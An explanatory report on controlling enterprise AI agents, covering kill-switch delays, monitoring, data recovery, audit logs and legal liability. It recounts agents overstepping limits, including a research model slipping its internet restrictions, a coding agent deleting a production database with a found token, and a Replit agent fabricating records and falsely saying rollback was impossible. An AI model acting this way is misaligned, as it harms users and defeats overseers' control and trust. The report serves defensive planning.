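An agent can do damage from the moment it misbehaves until a control takes effect. That time includes noticing the problem, deciding to stop the agent and carrying out the stop. In the following example, the agent makes five calls a second, the monitor takes 60 seconds to raise an alert and a person takes 30 minutes to decide. These three figures are assumptions. The 35 seconds needed to carry out the stop comes from *Control Room*, OpenAI's own announcement of 9 November.

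```
calls = rate × (detection + decision + enforcement)
      = 5 × (60 + 1,800 + 35)
      = 9,475
```

OpenAI says Control Room halts output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as counting the 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction, so any delay in passing on the decision would add to the total. Both versions give 35 seconds as a maximum, and many stops may be quicker. The figure applies only to OpenAI's research systems, so a company with a commercial kill switch would need to measure its own delay.

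The decision accounts for 9,000 of the 9,475 calls, and enforcement for only 175. Changing one delay at a time shows where an improvement would help most:

| Case | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 9,475 |
| Instant enforcement | 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 0 seconds | 9,300 |
| Faster decision | 60 seconds | 1 minute | 35 seconds | 775 |
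| Automatic stop | 60 seconds | 0 seconds | 35 seconds | 475 |
| Slow detection | 1 day | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 441,175 |

Delinea's survey suggests that the slow case isn't far-fetched.

Straiker promises to take an agent offline "in seconds", and CrowdStrike says its switch works "in real time". If these claims cover only enforcement, the switches improve the part of the example that matters least. Straiker's chief executive, Ankur Shah, recognises the problem of slow decisions, saying in the launch release that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that works outside business hours. But a customer still has to have someone on duty at night who is authorised to use the switch.

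OpenAI's own 30-minute limit for dismissing alerts is a sensible default because the agent stops even if nobody decides anything.

Defaults can fail, however. In September, a model in an OpenAI research run found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. NDTV reports that staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At five calls a second, that delay would allow about 45,000 calls. OpenAI announced Control Room about two months after the incident.

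The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm. An agent stuck in a loop might search the same timetable 9,475 times and waste little more than computing time, while another could do lasting damage with its first call.

### Who presses the switch

Like CrowdStrike, Straiker advertises a kill switch that a person triggers, with "a security practitioner making the call". But its launch release also says that the switch takes an agent offline when it "crosses a defined security boundary", and Shah writes that the product can cut an agent off "the second it shows risk of going rogue", both of which sound automatic. Buyers should ask which actions wait for a person and whether they can change that setting.

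Trust3 AI's Agent DOS lets a customer shut down an agent manually or have the software do it automatically based on the agent's security score. A customer who uses the automatic trigger has to trust the score. An attacker might lower it, for instance by feeding suspicious text to a competitor's customer-service agent until the software shuts the agent down.

Whether automatic stopping is worthwhile depends on the number of false alarms. In the invented company used earlier to explain detection, the monitor produced about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones a day. If each mistaken stop costs €20 in interrupted work, the false alarms cost €20,000 a day. Each correct stop would then have to prevent more than about €2,200 of harm that a slower human decision would have allowed. If a second check left ten false alarms and eight real ones, that threshold would fall to €25, and the company could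 let software stop many more kinds of agent.

OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring, which makes this possible, needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

A company can also pause an agent automatically and let a person decide whether to end it. This works well for a flight search, which the user can resume an hour later. It works less well if the agent has paid for an outbound flight but hasn't booked the return, or has taken a customer's money without issuing the ticket. The company should decide in advance where such an agent can safely stop. Sometimes the safest choice is to let it finish the current transaction and block the next one.

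Stopping a widely used service can do more harm than the agent would have done. IT Brew raises this concern about shutting down whole models, because important services may rely on them. As a precaution, Control Room denies all research requests if it fails. This delays research at OpenAI, but an airline that used the same rule for its customer-service agents might strand passengers whenever its control system went down.

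Broad pauses can be costly even in research. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion it paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code, and that tightening the security of those research environments caused "great cost and delays". A company planning its own shutdown rules would learn more from the cost of the pause alone.

IT Brew also asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the switch when AI is built into business software. The customer knows what depends on the agent, but the vendor may notice the same fault at many customers at once. A contract could let the vendor suspend the agent in a defined emergency and require the vendor to tell the customer immediately. Inside the customer's company, the security team may be too ready to stop an agent whose work it doesn't understand, while the manager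 who relies on that work may wait too long. It makes sense to let either pause the agent but require both to agree before it restarts.

The switch also needs protection. Someone who steals an administrator's login could use a fleet-wide stop to shut down much of a company's work. An agent that can change security settings might turn off the switch, a possibility IT Brew also raises. So no agent should have credentials for the system that controls it.

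### Can a kill switch be the main control?

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argues that companies will use more agents if they know they can stop them. He compares the kill switch to airbags in a car, according to Cybernews, and disagreed with AI company leaders' calls to slow AI development. JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, makes a similar case. He says only 17% of organisations run AI at production scale and blames a lack of trust and control, though JetStream gives no source for the figure in its launch statement.

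In the timing example, nearly all the calls get through before anyone uses the switch, which supports the objection from Ariel Parnes of Mitiga that a company has to know when to stop an agent. Parnes adds that the company must also know which agent to stop and be able to prove afterwards what it did. The example also supports Wing Security's view, adopted by NHI Mgmt Group, that a kill switch usually comes too late. Smith (2026) goes further in the opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, declaring the kill switch "dead" while defending containment. The difference between the two is partly a matter of wording, since cutting off an agent's network or credentials is a form of containment.

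Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch for all AI is "near impossible to implement today". His objection doesn't apply to a product that stops one customer's agent. He recommends that individual companies control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. Evoke sells software for monitoring agents, so it benefits from this advice.

Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik told CSO Online that the kill switch is an emergency brake, "not a rewind button", according to Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). It may prevent further actions without reversing earlier ones, such as messages an agent has already sent. She adds that its value depends on which systems it covers and whether an attacker has compromised the security software.

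Straiker reserves its kill switch for emergencies and agrees that the switch shouldn't work alone. Shah argues for having one anyway because blocking a single dangerous action leaves a compromised agent free to try another. This is a good argument when an attacker has manipulated the agent, because the attacker can keep changing the instructions until something gets through. It is weaker when the agent has made a single mistake, which blocking the action would fix.

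Limits set in advance are often better than a kill switch at preventing large losses. If the flight agent's payment card has a €500 limit, the agent can't spend more than that, however long it runs. A kill switch can only reduce the time it has to spend the money. But a spending limit won't help if the agent starts sending rude emails to customers, and no company can set a limit for every mistake an agent might make. A kill switch is most useful for problems that nobody predicted and that continue long enough for someone to notice.

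## Restoring what an agent changed

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its changes. If a company's accounts agent overwrites the bank details of 40 suppliers at 09:55 and someone cuts it off at 10:45, the wrong details are still in the database, and the next payment run will use them. When Cohesity (2026) announced its partnership with ServiceNow in March, it likewise said that disabling a misbehaving agent "alone is not enough".

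The traditional remedy is a full rollback, which replaces the whole database with an earlier copy and discards everything people have done since that copy was made. Vendors of recovery products for agents promise to reverse only what the agent changed.

### How a recovery product works

The software first has to identify which records the agent touched. Veeam's *Introducing Agent Commander* describes a graph that logs which files each agent read, changed or deleted. Rubrik says its product also captures the agent's prompts, memory and use of tools, so an administrator can see what led to a change. Identifying the records is harder if the accounts agent worked through an accountant's login, because its 40 changes would be mixed in with hers.

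Next, the software looks for the last clean copy. Backup systems take snapshots, which are copies of the data at one moment, and the company needs one from before 09:55. It also needs to keep its copies where the agent can't reach them. Cohesity's *Agent resilience in practice* (2026) describes an isolated copy that no single person or agent can alter, because critical changes require two people's approval.

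The software then writes the 40 old bank details from the copy into the live database. But if a colleague corrected one supplier's details by hand at 10:30, restoring the old value would undo that correction, so someone has to choose between the two values.

Finally, someone has to check what depended on the bad data. If a payment run at 10:15 used the wrong bank details, restoring the correct ones doesn't bring the money back. Cohesity's test of whether a company can recover includes understanding dependencies. Veeam's graph could show that the agent changed a supplier's file, but a buyer should ask whether it would also help an investigator find the payment.

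The agent itself may also need restoring, for example if an attacker plants instructions in its memory or a user wipes that memory by accident. Eric Brown, Cohesity's finance and operations chief, says in Frontier Enterprise's *Cohesity's COO/CFO* that he pressed reset instead of restart on an agent he had spent a long time setting up. This wiped its memory, and he had to rebuild the agent because he had no clean backup. In June 2026 Rubrik announced a version of its software for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork that it says can recover the agent's configuration as well as its code.

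### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the past moment to which a company can restore its data. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again. Companies usually set a target for each, such as losing no more than an hour of work and having the system working within four hours.

Suppose the company takes a copy every hour, on the hour, and discovers an agent's error after 50 minutes. The work it loses in a full rollback depends on when the error happened:

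| | Error soon after a copy | Error just before a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the error | 09:05 | 09:55 |
| Someone notices | 09:55 | 10:45 |
| Last clean copy | 09:00 | 09:00, because the 10:00 copy contains the error |
| Work lost in a full rollback | 55 minutes | 105 minutes |

```
work lost = (error − last clean copy) + (discovery − error)
```

With hourly copies, the first part can be up to 60 minutes and the second is 50, so the company loses between 50 and 110 minutes of work. Hourly copies therefore don't limit the loss to an hour.

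If staff enter two invoices a minute, a full rollback in the second case discards 210 of them. If the software can separate out the agent's 40 changes, the company keeps all 210 invoices and loses only any legitimate edits that someone made to those 40 records between 09:00 and 09:55.

More frequent copies reduce the first part of the loss. Some databases keep a continuous log of changes and can use it to rebuild the data as it stood at almost any moment. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, from the hosting company Railway, explains that Railway's version creates a second database alongside the live one. An engineer could rebuild the database as of 09:54 and copy the 40 bank details into the live one without any special product for agents. The hard part is knowing which 40 to copy, and help with that could make Rubrik's and Veeam's products worth paying for.

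Backups from before an error may also expire before anyone notices it. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27. If nobody notices an error for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains it, and restoring from a weekly one loses more work.

Recovery time depends partly on the amount of data. At one gigabyte a second, copying back a ten-terabyte database takes nearly three hours, while 40 records take almost no time once someone has identified them. A company can only find out its own recovery time by timing a restore. Railway also advises customers to practise restoring backups, because it considers a backup "unverified" until someone has restored it.

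### What Rubrik, Cohesity and Veeam offer

| | Rubrik Agent Rewind | Cohesity with ServiceNow and Datadog | Veeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds the damage | Traces the agent's prompts, memory and tool calls | ServiceNow or Datadog detects unexpected behaviour | Logs what each agent did to each file |
| What it restores | Files, databases, configurations and code | Databases, files, online applications, agent memory and more | Individual files |
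| Status | Generally available since February 2026 | Integrations still "planned" in August 2026 | First recovery offerings in preview in May 2026 |

Rubrik is furthest along. It announced Agent Rewind in August 2025 (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes*, 2025), saying the tool "will integrate" with agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Amazon's Bedrock. When Rubrik made the tool generally available in February 2026, as part of a larger product called Agent Cloud, it mentioned only Copilot Studio of those three platforms (Rubrik, 2026).

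Rubrik's descriptions of the rollback also vary. In its 2025 brochure, it promised to undo "exactly the agent's impact". In February it said more modestly that "we help correlate" a mistake with an earlier healthy snapshot, which suggests an administrator may still have to decide what to restore. On its current product page, Rubrik claims to reverse only the agent's changes, in minutes and with "no data loss". A buyer could test this by letting an agent damage a table while colleagues edit it, then rolling back the damage and checking whether the colleagues' edits survive.

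Cohesity relies on its partners to detect the damage and restores the data itself. Brown describes how ServiceNow would detect that an agent had deleted a file and start a workflow. Cohesity would then find the last good copy, restore it and report back. Cohesity's integration with Datadog would work similarly. In an example Cohesity (2026) gave in March, an agent misreads a new data format and deletes records from cloud storage. Datadog detects a fall in the number of stored objects within a minute and triggers a restore. Cohesity calls this a "representative" scenario and names no customer.

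A falling record count reveals deletions, but changing 40 bank details would leave the count the same. The two companies also promise to catch abnormal changes, which are harder to spot, but the example doesn't show how. An automatic restore could bring back data that a business deleted on purpose, perhaps because a customer had asked it to.

Cohesity's later advice fits poorly with such precise recovery. In August it wrote that a company needn't reconstruct what happened and can restore the agent, its data and the underlying systems together to a known good point. This is quicker to organise, and sensible if an attacker may still be inside, but it discards colleagues' work since then along with the agent's. Cohesity expected the ServiceNow integration later in 2026, and Briefly's news digest *Vendors building tools to clean up messes made by AI agents* also puts the launch before the end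 of the year.

By March 2026, Veeam had announced Agent Commander but hadn't released it. In February, Veeam (2026) said the product would arrive "in a future release". In May it launched a broader platform, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the platform's graph and five core domains were live. But little of the recovery domain seems to have been available, since Veeam (2026) announced only a preview of its first two recovery offerings, one of them for Microsoft 365. Veeam also describes restoring individual files, but the 40 bank details are a few rows in a large database, so a buyer should ask whether Veeam can restore those rows alone.

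### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes without affecting customers.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a long-lived Railway access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. The agent used it to instruct Railway's API, which takes commands from programs, to delete the volume that held the database. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours,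 but the API carried it out immediately. The whole sequence took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the same call had deleted all the volume's backups. He complained that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS began rebuilding records by hand, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

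Railway then recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. Neither account gives the age of the copy Railway used, so it's hard to tell whether PocketOS lost any recent bookings. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

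Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for similar help. The reply called the two cases "two very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguard, which was a snapshot in PocketOS's case, covers the deletion of a whole volume. A database runs a mistaken command the same way it runs an intended one.

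A company also shouldn't rely on the agent to tell it whether recovery is possible. Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a coding agent made by Replit wiped a production database, generated 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the team that a rollback was impossible. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company reversed the damage using saved checkpoints (*How reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026).

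### What a restore can't undo

| Class of action | Examples | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a record, changing a setting, deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the earlier version |
| Offsettable | Charging a customer, ordering computers, booking a flight | Refund, return or cancel, often at some cost |
| Irreversible | Leaking a file, sending a message, breaking into another company | Limit further harm, notify those affected, apologise |

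Recovery products deal with reversible actions. Some actions can only be offset by a second action, which rarely cancels out the first exactly. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. The supplier payments at 10:15 can be offset if the recipients send the money back, and are otherwise irreversible.

Whether an action can be reversed can depend on what the company has prepared. In April, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's API might not have been able to recover it, but now they have 48 hours to undo the deletion. A leaked password is only partly reversible. The company can replace it and shut out whoever has it, but can't undo the exposure of any files that person has already read.

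Vendors often advertise recovery by citing incidents it couldn't have reversed. Rubrik's brochure mentions agents that emailed users about invented login rules and leaked API keys. Cohesity cites a support bot at Cursor that made up a policy limiting subscribers to one device. Cursor had already lost subscriptions when a person corrected the bot three hours later. Cohesity also cites the intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 recorded actions and exposed credentials for four other services. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines from clean copies, but that wouldn't undo the break-in. Cohesity's claim that recovery "pays off regardless" of the threat is therefore too strong.

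### Which actions need approval first

CJ Combs of the consultancy Columbus told IT Brew that companies should treat agents "like interns" and make sure they can recover any data an agent is able to destroy. If a company has tested that recovery, the agent can usually edit and delete without asking. Fewer requests also mean less of the careless clicking that NIST warns about. Approval is most useful for actions that are both irreversible and seriously harmful:

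- permanently deleting data, or deleting the backups that would make a deletion reversible
- sending confidential data outside the company
- publishing a statement, writing to many customers at once or making a promise on the company's behalf
- paying a new recipient, or paying more than a set amount, where the company might not get the money back

The software should block outright any attempt by an agent to break into another company's systems, because the agent's owner has no right to approve it.

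The system that carries out the action should enforce the approval. PocketOS's agent bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour delay by using the API, and an instruction in the agent's prompt would have been even easier to bypass. Cohesity also recommends a separate layer that holds destructive actions for a person to review and doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation. In PocketOS's case, the approval screen would have needed to show that the volume held the live database, since a reviewer might well have approved a request to "delete unused staging volume".

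A delay can often replace an approval. Abdelwahab recommends putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". If a deletion becomes permanent only after two days, an agent can delete a volume without approval, and a person needs to approve only requests to skip the delay. This works if someone notices the missing data within two days, which is likely for a live database but much less likely for an archive that people open only for an annual audit.

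## Records that tie an action to a person or company

Suppose the accounts agent that overwrote 40 suppliers' bank details was using the login of an accountant named Clara. The database's log would show 40 changes by Clara. If money went missing, her employer might well suspect her of fraud, and she couldn't use the log to show that the agent had made the changes.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's (Pico, 2026, *68% of Organizations Can't Tell What's an AI Agent*).

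### What a record should contain

To show who did what, and on whose authority, a record of one of the 40 changes would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `accounts-agent-3` | Separates the agent from Clara and from other agents |
| Version | Agent software 2.4, with the model and standing instructions then in use | The same agent may behave differently after an update |
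| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Names the person who answers for the agent inside the company |
| Person who gave the task | Clara, 09:50: "Update the suppliers' postal addresses" | Shows what she asked for |
| Permission used | `suppliers:write` | Shows why the database allowed the change |
| Tool call | Replace the bank details of supplier 118 | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Result | Accepted, with the old and new values | Shows whether it succeeded |
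| Time | 09:55:03 | Puts the change in order with other events |

With all eight fields, an investigator can see that Clara asked for new addresses but the agent changed bank details. The permission covered both because it let the agent edit any part of a supplier's record.

If the agent handed part of the job to another agent, the record should also include the chain of delegation. In *Beyond the AI Agent Hype*, the identity vendor Ping Identity recommends recording the original sponsor and every later handoff. A delegation token can carry some of this information, but somebody has to save it before the token expires.

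If only the agent's own software writes the record, a fault in that software can corrupt the evidence along with the data. The database should therefore keep its own record of each change, with a task number that also appears in the agent's log, so that an investigator can compare the two.

### Telling the agent from the employee

Rig Security sells tools that separate Clara's activity from her agent's when they share a login. Its correlation engine, RICE, uses machine learning to match accounts and sessions across cloud services, company networks, login systems and endpoints. According to Nexithon Technologies, a sensor called Bifrost separates the agent's session from the employee's on the endpoint and can halt only the agent. Bifrost does this at the socket, the connection a program opens to another system, so Clara's browser could stay connected while the agent's program loses access.

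The evidence is probably strongest on the laptop, where the operating system tracks which program opened each connection. A cloud service's log may contain only Clara's account name, an internet address and a time. Software then has to infer from other records whether she or the agent was responsible. The inference is statistical and will sometimes be wrong, especially if Clara and the agent are using the same service at the same time.

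Rig doesn't appear to have published an error rate, such as how often its product mistakes an agent for an employee. SC Media writes that the engine matches identities "accurately" but gives no figure, and neither does Biometric Update's launch report. *Rig Security*, the product's listing on CrowdStrike Marketplace, advertises deeper visibility and faster detection, also without accuracy figures. SC Media adds that Fortune 200 companies in finance, insurance and healthcare already use the product, which shows demand but doesn't establish its accuracy.

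Even a low error rate could be unfair to Clara. Suppose her account performs 10,000 actions in a week, 9,500 by the agent and 500 by her, and the software mislabels 1% of each:

| | Labelled "agent" | Labelled "Clara" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | 9,405 | 95 |
| Clara's actions | 5 | 495 |

The software attributes 590 actions to Clara, but the agent took 95 of them (16%). An employer would need better evidence than the software's label to discipline her for one of those actions. The software's error rate matters much less for stopping the agent, because the software would mistake only five of Clara's actions for the agent's.

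Giving the agent its own login avoids most of this guesswork. Rig's approach is more useful for agents that employees have already connected to their own accounts, and for older systems that accept only people's logins. A new competitor, Dante Security, raised $10 million to develop a platform that links agents' activity to the employees responsible for them (Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*).

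### Naming an owner in advance

JetStream bases its records on a description of the work instead of a shared login. This description, the AI Blueprint, also guides its kill switch. It is a live map of the agents, models, data and tools in a workflow, and of "who or what is behind each action" (Fortune, 2026). JetStream Security says the Blueprint must exist before the workflow goes live, and that the software keeps it current afterwards.

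According to Help Net Security, JetStream combines four pieces of information when an agent acts: the person who invoked the action, the agent's identity, the system's intent and the product owner accountable for the agent. It also replaces the secret keys that agents would otherwise use to reach models with virtual keys tied to the approved Blueprint, according to JetStream Security's *Security-First AI Governance*. This should make attribution more reliable, because workflows no longer have to share a key.

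Some of the four pieces of information are more reliable than others. A login can establish which account invoked the action, but JetStream infers the system's intent from the Blueprint and the agent's past behaviour. The record should label the intent as inferred, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the software observed.

The owner is different again, because the company chooses one. JetStream promises a "provable owner" for every workflow, but it can prove only that the company assigned somebody. The head of accounts payable may own the accounts agent without having known about Clara's request. In its white paper, JetStream Security (2026) claims that every step is "explainable and attributable". A complete Blueprint could plausibly attribute a step to an owner, but explaining why a model chose that step is considerably harder and would take more than a map of the model's connections.

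### Proving that a person approved an action

iProov, which sells face verification, wants evidence that a particular person approved a particular action. Its test for effective oversight, according to Biometric Update's *iProov warns of ‘accountability vacuum’ with rise of autonomous AI agents*, is that the right person decides, has enough context to make a real choice, and leaves a time-stamped record tied to a verified identity. The aim, writes its chief executive, Andrew Bud (2026), is to ensure that a human made the judgement, "that we know who did, and that they can answer for it."

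iProov scheduled a demonstration of the cryptographic part for the RSA security conference in March 2026. The launch coverage doesn't give the technical design, but a system of this kind could work as follows:

1. Ordinary software, not the agent, writes out the proposed action, such as "Change supplier 118's bank account to the one ending 4471."
2. Clara reads it on her phone and passes a face check.
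3. Her phone signs a hash of that text with a private key that only her phone holds.
4. The database checks the signature and makes the change only if the agent's request matches the text.

The agent couldn't alter the details afterwards, just as it couldn't alter a signed mandate in Google's payment protocol, AP2. The saved signature would also make it hard for Clara to deny approving the change, unless someone had stolen or tampered with her phone.

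A face check without the signature shows that Clara was at the screen, but a company would still need to link her to the exact change. Microsoft (2026) advertises iProov's technology for this kind of check, as a way to confirm "genuine human presence before high-risk actions".

Neither a face check nor a signature shows that Clara read the request carefully before approving it.

### A log that reveals tampering

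Someone who wants to hide a mistake may try to edit the log. Many products advertise a "tamper-evident audit trail", including one from the vendor aizome in AWS Marketplace's *Aizome Platform*, which doesn't explain the method. A common one is a hash chain. The software computes a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

```
code 1 = hash(entry 1)
code 2 = hash(entry 2 + code 1)
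code 3 = hash(entry 3 + code 2)
```

The codes below are invented and shortened. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, each would have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original code | Code if someone rewrites entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:50, Clara asks for new addresses | `4c1e` | `4c1e` |
| 2. 09:55, the agent changes bank details | `9a07` | `d352` |
| 3. 10:45, an administrator disables the agent | `71fb` | `0e68` |

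Suppose an intruder edits entry 2 to attribute the change to Clara. The entry no longer matches `9a07`. If the intruder replaces that code with `d352`, entry 3 no longer matches `71fb`. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute that code too, and the chain will then look consistent.

The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with an outside auditor. If the auditor holds `71fb` and the log now ends in `0e68`, somebody has changed the log. The outside copy also shows if someone has deleted the last entry, which the log alone wouldn't show because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. If the company sends a code only on the hour, an intruder at 10:50 could still rewrite the 10:45 entry undetected.

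A hash chain can't recover an action that the software never logged, or prove that the first entry was true. If the agent's software wrongly recorded that Clara had asked for new addresses, the chain would preserve the error.

Missing log entries are a particular problem in cloud services because a company usually can't search a supplier's server for other traces, as an investigator could search a laptop's disk. The security company Mitiga says defence in the cloud depends completely on logs, according to Help Net Security's *Mitiga unveils Agentic Runtime Security for cloud, SaaS, identity, and AI protection* (2026). Mitiga sells log analysis, but the point is sound. For agents on employees' machines, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security research, recommends numbat, a free tool from Perplexity AI that collects records from hooks, network logs and session files on disk.

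A company also can't log agents it doesn't know about. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security. It found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents, even though 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Comparing independent records can expose some of the gaps. For example, the bank's records may show a payment that no agent or employee has logged.

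### Four findings that vendors tend to merge

When a vendor promises to show "who was behind" an action, the phrase could refer to any of four findings:

| Finding | Evidence that would support it | Result in Clara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential someone used | The database's login records | Clara's login |
| Which agent used it | The agent's own identity, or records from the endpoint | The accounts agent |
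| Who authorised the task | The original request and any signed approval | Clara authorised new addresses, but not new bank details |
| What caused the harm | The full sequence, tests of the agent and interviews | Perhaps a fraudulent email that the agent read, together with an overly broad permission |

Rig mainly addresses the second finding and iProov the third. JetStream covers parts of the first three and adds an owner. None of these products can settle the fourth by itself, because an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the email, the permission or the agent had been different.

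At Meta, an employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without permission, and the colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data for hours. This account comes from Biometric Update, which reports it third-hand from The Information. If the account is right, the log of the final change would probably name the colleague and not the agent. An investigator would need the forum post to connect the agent to the change, and would still have to decide how much of the harm came from the bad advice and how much from acting on it unchecked.

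### Using the records in court

In US federal courts, a company that offers a log as evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the company claims it is. For machine records, the company can meet this requirement by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system produces accurate results.

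Proving in US federal court that an electronic record is authentic often used to require a witness. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) has let a qualified person use a written certificate to authenticate a record that an electronic system generated, such as an agent's log. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, and the certifier usually shows that the copy and the original have the same hash. A company that relies on either rule must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

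Authenticating a record doesn't prove that its contents are true, and the other side can still object on other grounds, including hearsay. Courts generally don't treat a purely machine-generated entry as hearsay, because no person made the statement. But if a reviewer typed "Clara approved this", the company may need a hearsay exception, such as the one for business records.

Rig's label could face a harder challenge than a plain login record. If an expert relied on it to testify that Clara made the change, the judge could consider the method's known or potential error rate, one of the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A customer that expects to use such labels in a dispute should get the error rate from the vendor beforehand.

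A good log can also hurt the company that keeps it, because the injured party in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant records and use the company's own statements against it. If the log shows that Clara approved 40 changes in 80 seconds, her signatures prove that she approved them, and the timing suggests that she read none of them carefully. If the agent's listed owner left the company in March, the log is evidence that nobody was supervising the agent.

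Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a company that should have preserved an agent's logs for a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, if the logs are lost for good. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the logs, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A company should therefore decide how long to keep its agents' logs before anything goes wrong, and suspend routine deletion as soon as it expects a claim.

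## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

A good log can show whose agent caused the harm, but not who has to pay for it. An agent isn't a legal person, so someone who has lost money can't sue it and must bring a claim against a person or company, such as the model's developer, the deployer that ran the agent, the employee who gave it the task or the vendor that sold the controls.

An agent identity makes it easier to find who might be liable. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on the software registry RubyGems to OpenAI's agents. The researchers pointed to packages with "oai" in their names and code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. Anyone can put "oai" in a name, so a verified identity would have been much better evidence.

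Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Otto reports that the bill would require companies that provide agents to link each one to its human operator's identity. But an identified operator who had taken every reasonable precaution could still owe nothing. A vendor that promises to "assign" liability through an identity can't keep that promise, because only a court, a statute or a contract can assign liability.

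The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so claimants have to use older law:

| Route | Likely defendant | What the claimant must prove | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the agreement | A binding agreement, a breach and a resulting loss | The terms, the order and proof of whose agent placed it |
| Agency | A company whose employee or contractor caused the harm | That this person acted for the company, within their authority or job | The task, the delegation and the person's role |
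| Negligence | Deployer, developer or vendor | A duty of care, carelessness and a loss it caused | Risk assessments, tests, alerts and staff's response times |
| Product liability | Developer or vendor | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers | Software versions, known faults and updates |
| Computer-misuse law | Whoever broke in or directed the break-in | Unauthorised access, usually intentional or knowing | The agent's instructions, the credential it used and what staff knew |

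### Contracts that agents make

Suppose Ana's flight agent orders ten computers for $12,000 and her employer refuses to pay. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract even if no person knew what the program was doing or read the terms. The employer can't refuse to pay merely because no employee approved the order.

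The shop must still prove that the order came from the employer. Section 9 lets it prove this in any manner, including by showing how effective its security procedure was. A security procedure is an agreed or legally required way to check who sent a record or whether someone has altered it, such as a code or encryption. A signature made with the flight agent's own key would be strong evidence, and one made with a shared key would be weaker.

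This is the closest the law comes to assigning responsibility based on an identity, and it applies only to transactions that both sides agreed to conduct electronically. Under Section 9, the legal effect of the order also depends on the surrounding circumstances and any agreement between the parties. If the agent presented a token that allowed it only to book flights, the employer could argue that the shop should have known the agent had no authority to buy computers. That argument would be weaker if the agent had bought from the shop before and the employer had paid.

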